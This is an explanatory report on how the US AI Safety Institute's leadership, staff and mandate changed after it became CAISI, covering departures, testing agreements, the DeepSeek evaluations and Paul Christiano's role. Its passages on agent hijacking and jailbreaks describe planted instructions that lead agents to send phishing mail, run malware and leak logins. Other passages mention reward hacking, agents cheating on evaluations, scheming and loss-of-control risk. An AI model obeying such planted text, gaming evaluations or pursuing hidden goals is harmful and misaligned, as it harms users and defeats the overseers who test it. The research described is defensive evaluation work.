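# Technical leadership of the US AI Safety Institute after it became CAISI in 2025

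## The institute's first leaders and their departures

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal unit that tested frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and wrote guidance on making them safer. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and renamed it again in autumn 2026. At least four of the seven people who led the institute in 2024 had left by the end of 2025, but their departures do not look like a purge when examined individually.

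The director ran the unit and was accountable for it. Technical leadership, meaning decisions about what to test, how, and to what standard, came largely from other people, and not all of them left when the director did.

### A testing body without powers

NIST develops measurement methods and standards that companies can choose to adopt, rather than regulations, and it had already published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, the AI Risk Management Framework. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, explained why it was placed at NIST in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of a public interview. The institute combined testing, guidance and research, which was unusual for a government body. Kelly argued that the three had to inform one another because so much about the models was still unknown, and that NIST had the scientific base to do all three. She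 also said that frontier models were changing so fast that the institute had to be nimble, and gave this as a reason why "we're not a regulatory organization."

The testing grew out of a 2023 agreement that predated the institute. The White House persuaded the leading developers to offer the government access to their newest models before release, as the political philosopher Rob Reich recounted in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk about his time as the institute's senior adviser. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The institute was to design and run the tests that the companies had agreed to. The tests mainly assessed whether a model could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or mount cyberattacks, and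 whether it could copy itself without human help.

Participation was voluntary, and the institute could not block a release whatever its tests found. Reich thought the companies had good reason to take part anyway. They could say that they were not the only ones evaluating their models, and outside testing might help them if a disaster led to questions of liability. The government also took a risk, because a company might treat a test as a seal of approval. The staff therefore repeatedly said that they did not certify models as safe and had looked only at a few specific dangers.

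During Kelly's year in charge, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Reich said such agreements also specified how testers would access a model and when anyone could share the results.

Congress never authorised the institute or gave it its own funding. The Commerce Department paid for it out of what Reich called "couch change". About 20 to 25 people attended a staff retreat in the summer of 2024. Because the institute was so small and had no statutory basis, a few departures could matter a great deal.

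### The seven posts of 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed the institute's first leaders in two rounds. On 7 February 2024, she named a director and a chief technology officer, whose duties are described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. She named five more leaders on 16 April (Axios, *Biden administration taps top AI talent*, 2024). The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes their duties.

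| Person | Post | What the post was for | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Running the institute and coordinating with the rest of government | White House economic adviser who helped shape Biden's AI order |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Leading the main technical programmes | NIST scientist who led work on the AI Risk Management Framework |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Designing and running tests of frontier models | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit; earlier at OpenAI |
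| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Shaping the strategy and explaining it to outsiders | Head of the AI division at a University of Southern California institute; former defence and intelligence research manager |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Managing operations, staff and the flow of decisions | Deputy chief operating officer of another Commerce agency |
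| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Bringing in the views of civil society groups | Stanford professor of political science |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Working with foreign institutes and standards bodies | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office |

Tabassi and Christiano held the technical posts, and their duties overlapped on paper. According to the February announcement, Tabassi would lead "key technical programs" and contribute to research, guidance and the evaluation of models, including large language models. According to the April announcement, Christiano would design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that bear on national security. He would also advise on how to run such tests and how to reduce the risks they revealed. Most likely, Tabassi ran the broad programme, continuing her long-standing measurement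 and standards work at NIST, while Christiano handled the hands-on testing of new models.

This seems to have held in practice. Reich recalled that Christiano was responsible for developing and administering the tests, though he mistakenly called Christiano the chief technology officer. In the CSIS interview, Kelly also cited Christiano to show her team's strength, as one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The chief technology officer's departure therefore did not deprive the institute of the person who ran its model tests.

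### How each of them left

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Donald Trump's inauguration. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which had given the institute its first assignments. The revocation did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, but it left the unit without a stated purpose under the new president. Kelly announced her departure on LinkedIn. In the passages that reporters quoted, she gave no reason for leaving and made no complaint, and she wrote that AISI's future was "bright" and that no other group in the government could match its technical skill. She then joined Anthropic, one of the two developers that had signed testing agreements during her tenure. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* gives her title there as Head of Beneficial Deployments, and The Daily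 Beast's *Biden staffers find powerful new home to keep up fight against Trump* dates her arrival to March.

Tabassi's move became public before Kelly's. On 30 January, Brookings (2025), the Washington research organisation, announced that she would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative from 10 March. She said she took the post for the chance to combine technical expertise with strategic foresight in policy research. The announcement came ten days after Trump's inauguration. Organisations rarely fill such a senior post so quickly, so Tabassi had probably begun planning the move before he took office.

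Her last day at the institute is harder to determine. The Brookings announcement describes her as NIST's chief AI adviser and does not mention AISI. She already had that title when she became the institute's chief technology officer, and she may have held both posts until she left or given up the institute post earlier.

Reich is the only one of the seven who has explained his departure at length. Stanford had lent him to the government under an arrangement that lets universities and foundations pay for people who work as federal employees, and a university programme covered part of the cost, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. He left on 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration. He had seriously considered staying, but the work was using up his sabbatical, he had other projects to finish before returning to full duties at Stanford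 in September, and he could not tell what would become of the institute.

Russell was also on loan, from the University of Southern California. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Adam Russell* credits him with developing AISI's strategic vision, which came out in May 2024. According to the page, he later directed the university institute's AI division and then went on a second loan, to the National Science Foundation, where he leads an initiative called X-Labs. The page does not give the date his AISI assignment ended or the reason. A 2025 event listing, Tethics & Chill's *Inside the Guardrails*, already describes him as a former official who was back in charge of the division. Such loans ordinarily end with a return to the lending employer, and neither page suggests that anyone cut his short.

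There is no public record of when Campbell and Latonero left or where they went. Campbell's official biography, NIST's *Mara Quintero Campbell* (2024), still listed her 2024 title when NIST last updated it on 27 June 2025. This is poor evidence that she still held that position, because the page also used the institute's old name more than two weeks after NIST announced the new one. Latonero's profile on the OECD's AI site, *Mark Latonero*, is older and lists the White House job he held before joining the institute.

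Christiano's service continued past the change of administration.

### The job cuts of February 2025

Two weeks after Kelly's exit, news outlets reported that the institute was about to lose most of its staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 February that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff who administered the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Axios wrote that the cuts meant the institute "is gutted", although they had not yet taken place. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice that day, but that according to some of its sources the administration had not settled how many people to dismiss.

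The fear was reasonable because the administration was targeting probationary employees, typically people in their first year at an agency. Meyer noted that most of the institute's staff fell into that group because the institute was so new. NIST had about 3,400 employees, so the plan would have removed roughly one in seven across the agency and a far larger share at AISI. Political events also supported the fear. The institute's staff had received no invitation to the AI summit in Paris that month, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), and Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

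On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15 per cent of the number in the February reports. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025) added that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals and quoted a dismissed employee who complained that NIST was acting as if a recent California court ruling against such firings did not apply to it.

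These figures leave 31 people outside the CHIPS offices whose units neither report names, and one or two of them could have done administrative work at the institute. Reich's account makes a larger loss unlikely. In his talk, published on 11 March, he said that the vast majority of the people hired under Biden were still working there and that, as far as he knew, the cuts had not reached the institute, though he had left two months earlier. He also worried that the "blunt force" of the government-wide cuts might still wreck the institute by accident. Further cuts were possible. AIP's science policy bulletin *The Week of Mar 3, 2025* (2025) reported that it was still unclear whether the larger cut at NIST would go ahead, and that the White House had told agencies to draw up plans for further layoffs by mid-March and mid-April.

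The February number kept circulating anyway. An article in Lawfare attributed it to an announcement by Trump, though it had come from unnamed sources, and repeated the warning that the layoffs might gut the institute. Readers who saw only the first coverage could easily conclude that the administration had emptied the institute.

### Resignations, ended loans and the charge of a purge

No available record shows that the administration dismissed any of the seven. Kelly and Tabassi resigned and took other jobs. Reich and Russell returned to the universities that had lent them, and Reich did so by choice before Trump took office. The departures of Campbell and Latonero are undocumented, so they may have been dismissed. Reich said in his talk that Kelly and the few others who had gone by March left voluntarily for other opportunities, which makes dismissal somewhat less likely.

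Even voluntary departures can result from a change of administration, which can leave leaders unsure whether their work will continue. Reich named uncertainty about the institute's future among his reasons for leaving, and Kelly had come from Biden's White House, where she had worked on the order that Trump revoked. NIST also had no permanent head at the time, because its director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body. Much of the institute's leadership left around the change of government, while most of the staff below them stayed through at least early March.

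Others later held the director's post, including Chris Fall, who was appointed in April 2026 and resigned that July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). There is no sign that anyone succeeded Tabassi as chief technology officer. NIST's slides for a briefing to its advisory committee on 10 June 2025 (NIST, 2025) listed new and acting officials across the agency and described the institute's conversion into CAISI, but named no chief technology officer for the unit. The omission is weak evidence, because the slides covered NIST as a whole and did not list the unit's own staff. Whether anyone has held the title since Tabassi remains unconfirmed.

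## The new mandate: security and standards

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. Its remaining staff went on testing frontier models and writing guidance, but Lutnick narrowed the range of harms they were to look for and added the study of AI systems from America's adversaries.

### Lutnick's announcement

Lutnick's stated reasons concerned regulation and speech, not anything the institute had done. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards." He did not explain why the word "safety" was dropped from the name, but presumably the administration associated it with restrictions on companies and on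 what models could say.

This complaint makes little sense if it is about AISI, which had no power to limit anyone. It better fits Biden's AI order, which the White House later said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." In an opinion article the next day, Carvao (2025) also found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", since he promised both to free innovators from standards and to keep their systems secure by national security standards.

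The statement also said that CAISI would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It listed six functions for CAISI, several of them similar to AISI's work.

### The old and new functions compared

AISI had set out its aims in a strategic vision in May 2024. According to NIST, the vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes its scope as a spectrum of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. The table compares that strategy with Lutnick's list.

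| Function | AISI, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Test advanced models for new risks across the whole spectrum | Lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Guidelines | Advise on assessing models and reducing their risks | Advise on measuring and improving the security of AI systems | Narrowed |
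| Voluntary standards | Supply research and guidance that standards could build on | Help industry develop standards, with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Kept |
| Foreign models | Not a stated goal | Compare American and adversary systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| International work | Coordinate with other countries on AI safety | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure American dominance of AI standards | Kept, with a new aim |
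| Wider social harms | Individual rights among the risks covered | Not mentioned | Dropped |

Testing narrowed less than the table might suggest. AISI's tests had already concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks, and the words "such as" left Lutnick's list open to other risks. But AISI had also tested whether a model could copy itself without human help, and Lutnick's examples include nothing like that. Testing for a risk that nobody has yet demonstrated would be harder to justify under the new wording.

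The aim of the international work changed more than its partners did. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce wanted societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. Lutnick wanted CAISI to protect American companies from other countries' rules. The group of national institutes that AISI helped launch continued as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST also lists further joint work with the UK institute in 2026.

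The break was sharper on social harms. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revision as future work. NIST also kept some work on deepfakes, but this was in its Information Technology Laboratory and was aimed at providing a tool for forensic examiners.

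### The seventeen taskings

The instruction about the framework came from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 with more than 90 recommended actions for federal bodies. The full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), mentions CAISI in seventeen actions, counting one sentence that appears twice. The table groups these actions roughly as CAISI does on a recruitment page.

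| Type of tasking | Number | What the White House asked for |
|---|---|---|
| National security evaluations | 3 | Test frontier models with their developers for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks; build and maintain the tests (listed twice) |
| Foreign AI | 3 | Assess adversaries' systems for backdoors and influence; check Chinese models for censorship and party talking points; help gather intelligence on foreign projects |
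| Security research | 3 | Join a defence research programme on how models work and how to control them; help run a hackathon; help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders |
| Guidelines and standards | 4 | Help write guidelines for agencies' own evaluations, and standards for secure data centres, for AI in the intelligence agencies and for incident response |
| Coordination | 3 | Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year; help set up a centre for sharing threat information; advise agencies' security officers |
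| Recruitment | 1 | Help bring leading AI researchers into government |

CAISI leads only a few of these outright: the frontier tests, the two assessments of foreign models and the twice-yearly meetings. It works on most of the others with partners, often the military, the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies. Sharing the work was sensible, since a unit as small as AISI had been could not have done all seventeen alone. The arrangement also drew CAISI further into national security work.

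CAISI's task in the defence programme would have suited the old institute just as well. The programme covers interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output, and control, the methods for keeping a system within set limits. The White House justified it by admitting that experts often cannot explain what frontier systems do, which makes them hard to trust when lives are at stake. LawAI, a legal research organisation, judged that the plan's actions in this area would probably help make frontier AI more secure.

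By March 2026, CAISI had condensed its work into five focus areas. Andrew Kane, its chief of staff, appears as the presenter in slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee:

- Support the spread and use of AI throughout the US economy.
- Shape international conditions in favour of American AI.
- Track competition with China.
- Support the secure deployment of American AI.
- Protect American AI from adversaries.

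CAISI's list of focus areas does not explicitly include finding out whether American models are dangerous, but later in the same slides CAISI describes tests of models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The list is therefore a better guide to how CAISI presented itself to the administration than to what its testers did.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI applied its new instructions in a comparison of Chinese and American models, published on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the staff compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and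 federal agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks at 35 per cent lower average cost, even though DeepSeek's models had a reputation for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini.

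The security results were more lopsided. CAISI tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email, by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

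Finally, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted the inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in their answers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. The test came directly from the Action Plan and had no counterpart in AISI's mandate.

Lutnick presented the findings as a national victory. He credited Trump's plan, declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would increase support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

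In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek "a political hit piece disguised as science." Hartford makes uncensored open models and so has a stake in the argument, but several of the objections are serious. CAISI had found no backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. It had not tested other open models such as Llama or Mistral, so readers could not tell whether the weaknesses were specific to DeepSeek or common among open models. It tested for Chinese political bias but not for American bias. Outsiders could not reproduce the results from private benchmarks.

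Hartford also accused NIST of failing to distinguish between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running a downloaded copy on one's own machine, where the data can stay. The distinction matters for privacy, but it is a weaker objection to the hijacking and jailbreaking results, because a model that follows malicious instructions can do harm wherever it runs.

The complaint about open models is only partly right, since gpt-oss is one, but a single example from one company is not enough to separate the effect of DeepSeek's training from the effect of being open. Developers may have trained a model on public test questions, knowingly or not. Private benchmarks avoid that problem, but they require readers to trust the tester.

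CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation, of V4 Pro in May 2026, suggests that the political framing did not determine the results. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier but found it cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, which made Lutnick's claim about cost harder to repeat. The staff had chosen the benchmarks in advance, and they reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they were running the model properly.

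The V4 results also show how much the choice of test matters. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, V4 solved 74 per cent of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 had scored roughly level with the leading American models.

### Agent hijacking before and after the change

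The hijacking test in the 2025 DeepSeek report grew out of work that AISI published on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. NIST has since edited the page, now titled *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, to credit CAISI's technical staff.

Hijacking works because an agent usually receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. An attacker can hide a command in an email or a web page, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. The staff studied this with AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters a planted instruction while doing an ordinary office task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted such attacks better than most models.

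The model at first seemed fairly robust, with the strongest existing attack succeeding 11 per cent of the time. The staff and testers from the UK institute then designed attacks for this particular model, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had not used while designing it. A model can therefore look safe merely because nobody has yet attacked it seriously. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent when the attacker could try 25 times.

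CAISI continued and expanded this work. By March 2026 its staff had an automated system that generated attacks, kept the most effective ones and created variations of them. NIST told its advisory committee that staff could use the system to compare American and Chinese models. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI ran 31 public attacks on each model and scored it on the most effective one. AISI had developed the method on an American model to learn how to test agents properly. CAISI also used it to measure how far Chinese models lagged.

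CAISI also used this research to develop guidance. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, citing the hijacking study as evidence of the danger. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers models with planted backdoors and attacks through data. It also covers models that nobody has tampered with but that "pursue misaligned objectives", meaning goals other than those their developers or users intended.

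Misaligned objectives are a central concern of AI safety research, and here CAISI treated them as a security problem. It also asked about human approval for consequential actions and ways to monitor agents and undo their actions. It excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST had covered in separate draft guidance on misuse. CAISI received about 400 replies. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, warned in its reply of a possible loss of control over agents and urged faster research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Researchers could evidently still raise such concerns with CAISI, as long as they tied them to security.

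### The testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which extended voluntary testing beyond the two companies that had signed with AISI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before deployment, test them again after release and do joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations Lutnick assigned to CAISI eleven months earlier.

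The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued with revised terms. NIST wrote that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identified the partners as those two companies. NIST did not publish the changes clause by clause. The renegotiation is good evidence that the administration wanted the agreements to serve its priorities, but weak evidence that the tests changed.

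By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. It has published few of these evaluations. According to NIST, CAISI shares results with developers in confidence so that they can improve their safeguards. Most of the published model evaluations concern Chinese systems, so they underrepresent CAISI's work on American ones.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its version of the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, a presidential order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsibility for a new classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Senator Ted Budd noted this in a letter to the White House, which asked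 that CAISI keep its role alongside those agencies and protested against a reported halt to its publications (Budd, 2026).

### A new name or a new mission?

Observers disagreed from the first day about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the announcement as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. MeriTalk's headline said the department had ditched safety, but its article added that Lutnick had indicated the rebrand would not abandon safety concerns. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) took a middle position, describing more attention to the potential of commercial AI while evaluations of safety and vulnerabilities continued.

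The testing record supports MacKenzie's view. Pre-deployment evaluations continued, and more companies joined them. The UK institute remained a partner, as did the federal agencies in the TRAINS taskforce, which AISI had founded to pool government expertise on dangerous model capabilities. NIST reported in 2026 that the taskforce had kept growing under CAISI. People who valued AISI mainly for telling the government whether a new model might help build a weapon therefore lost little when it became CAISI in June 2025.

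People who valued the institute's concern for individual rights lost a good deal. None of the functions in Lutnick's statement covers those rights, and the Action Plan pushed NIST's wider AI work in the same direction. Checking Chinese models for party narratives is not a substitute, because it addresses foreign influence rather than harm that American systems might do to Americans. The new vocabulary probably also changed technical priorities. Staff could still study models that pursue the wrong goals, but they now had to justify that work on security grounds. The same small staff also had to take on new tasks, such as tracking Chinese competition and encouraging the use of AI.

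The technical work that survived the first name change also continued after the second. In September 2026, the unit told applicants on NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page that the seventeen taskings "remain relevant". It listed among its teams' current work pre-deployment evaluations, agent hijacking and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task.

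## Who directed the testing: Paul Christiano and the six teams

Paul Christiano, AISI's best-known technical leader under Biden, kept leading technical work after Donald Trump took office and AISI became CAISI. His role shrank later, apparently for reasons largely unrelated to the change of president. By September 2026 he was an adviser who worked one day a week and took no part in model evaluations.

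### A disputed appointment

Before Raimondo appointed him in April 2024, Christiano had launched an initiative for independent evaluation of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). The initiative later moved to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Before launching it, he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people intend. He had also been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose that company's board. He therefore had past ties to both developers that later signed testing agreements with AISI.

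The reported objections were about a different tie, Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI catastrophes. In March 2024, before his appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the appointment because they feared these links could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how many employees felt this way.

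His defenders mostly talked about his competence. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists argued that Christiano was qualified for some of the institute's assigned tasks. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, told Axios that he was "precisely the caliber of expert we need now." Neither remark answers the objection, since a highly qualified expert can still give too much weight to one kind of risk. The tests are better evidence, because under Christiano they concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks, which are ordinary national security concerns, and the Trump administration kept both on CAISI's list.

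### From technical lead to adviser

On his website, Christiano describes himself as the former technical lead of both the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI. If so, he still held that role after the institute became CAISI in June 2025. "Technical lead" may be his own description rather than a formal title. Raimondo had appointed him "head of AI safety", and it is unclear whether he kept that title after the administration dropped "safety" from the unit's name.

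No dated announcement records when he became an adviser, but the change came between June 2025 and August 2026. The best evidence is *Paul Christiano*, an undated profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. According to the profile, he is a technical advisor at CAISI and "previously ran" the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit he founded. He returned to running ARC in August 2026, so the profile must be older than that.

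Christiano announced his return to ARC as executive director on 4 August 2026. He planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research, which aims to explain how a neural network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. If such explanations were good enough, developers could predict how a model would act in untested situations. He stayed at CAISI one day a week as a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government at most 130 days a year and may hold outside jobs, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. He wrote that he might do more government work later.

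His reasons were about research, and he made no complaint about the administration. He considered evaluations important because they can reveal that a model has the wrong goals and give regulators something to act on. But he worried that developers would have no good way to fix the problem once a test found it. He estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. By his own estimate, ARC had about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

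The timing was still bad for CAISI because its director, Chris Fall, had resigned two weeks earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nothing on record connects the two decisions.

### The OpenAI appointment

On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI Group PBC and holds a large stake in it. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

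Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards as a director and that he "served" as an adviser to CAISI, which suggests that he had left the government. The Foundation's announcement contradicts both points. It describes him as a current senior technical advisor who, in that role, will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

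The first half of the recusal was hard to avoid because federal law generally bars government employees, including temporary ones, from working on matters in which an organisation they help direct has a financial interest. The second half goes further and covers models made by Google, Anthropic or DeepSeek. This makes sense because a bad result for a rival's model could help OpenAI, and because evaluators see confidential details of unreleased models, which no company would want a competitor's board member to read.

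### What a recused adviser can still do

Christiano can still advise CAISI on hiring, on research into how models work, and on how officials should interpret rapid progress in AI. He can probably also help with the science of measurement, as long as he doesn't work on particular models. CAISI has plenty of such measurement work. NIST's March 2026 slides for its advisory committee listed draft guidelines on making automated evaluations valid and reproducible, along with publications on the statistics of evaluation and on monitoring models after release.

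The limits of Christiano's recusal are unclear. CAISI was also planning guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI would benefit directly from effective protection, so advising on the guidelines could count as an OpenAI matter even if they never name the company. Designing a new test might also count as taking part in an evaluation if colleagues later run it on OpenAI's models. The Foundation's one sentence on recusal does not settle either question. Under a strict reading, Christiano has little left to do, but a loose one would leave him a good deal of influence over how CAISI tests models.

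There is a reasonable case for keeping Christiano. People with his experience are scarce, and he has worked on the government's tests since the institute's first months. He has also been willing to criticise the industry since joining OpenAI's board. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, November 2026) quotes him on the AI labs' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour they can verify.

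But being open about a conflict of interest does not remove it. Christiano now has duties to an organisation whose wealth depends partly on OpenAI's success, and the CAISI staff who test OpenAI's models have a colleague on the committee that oversees those models' safety. He is recused from their decisions, but they still know he is on the committee. Rival developers might also become more cautious about giving CAISI unreleased models, though no developer is known to have objected. Outsiders have no way to check that the recusal is working.

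The recusal looks broad enough to deal with the most direct conflicts. Its main drawback is that CAISI loses expertise, because Christiano can't do the work he knew best, which the institute had hired him to do. That leaves one day a week of general advice, which may be worth having but is not technical leadership of the testing.

### The six teams

Small teams that often work together do the testing. The careers page that NIST updated on 30 September 2026 describes six of them.

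| Team | Subject | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks on AI agents and other security failures | Attack agents by hand and with automated tools; test for hijacking, jailbreaks, poisoned data and reward hacking; write security guidelines |
| Applied Systems | AI in real workplaces | Run field tests and productivity studies; check whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to |
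| Chem/Bio | Chemical and biological capabilities | Build and run tests, including tests of models that predict or design biological molecules |
| Cyber | Offensive hacking capabilities | Test whether models can find software flaws, write code to exploit them and automate cyber operations |
| Frontier Assessment | General capabilities of US and foreign models | Evaluate models before release; compare their costs; brief officials on AI progress |
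| Partnerships | Relations with companies, universities and standards bodies | Manage agreements; write guidelines; coordinate work on voluntary standards |

The Frontier Assessment team's work is closest to Christiano's original job. The team works with developers on pre-deployment evaluations and builds the systems that let staff test a new model quickly. It also develops better scoring methods. For example, it looks for ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks, because a pass-or-fail score can stay at zero while a model gets steadily closer to a solution.

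The Chem/Bio and Cyber teams need expertise that is hard for a small unit to keep in-house, and they work with specialists elsewhere in government. CAISI chairs the TRAINS taskforce, whose other members in March 2026 were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Some of the people who shape a test about pathogens, for example, may therefore work outside CAISI.

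For some of the agent security work, CAISI staff built a replica of Google's workplace software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. An agent can then read email and handle documents much as it would at a real company. CAISI also published research on how agents cheat on evaluations, a problem that could make any of the teams' results misleading.

Applied Systems has the weakest connection to national security. In May 2026, GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* identified Stevie Bergman as its head and quoted Bergman on the need to help organisations work out which AI system suits their purposes. One CAISI project aimed to make it easier for healthcare, finance and education to adopt AI agents. Bergman said that experts in a field explain what they need to know about a system, CAISI helps through pilots and evaluations,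 and the lessons go into papers and guidelines. This fits the administration's wish to spread the use of AI, but it is also traditional NIST work.

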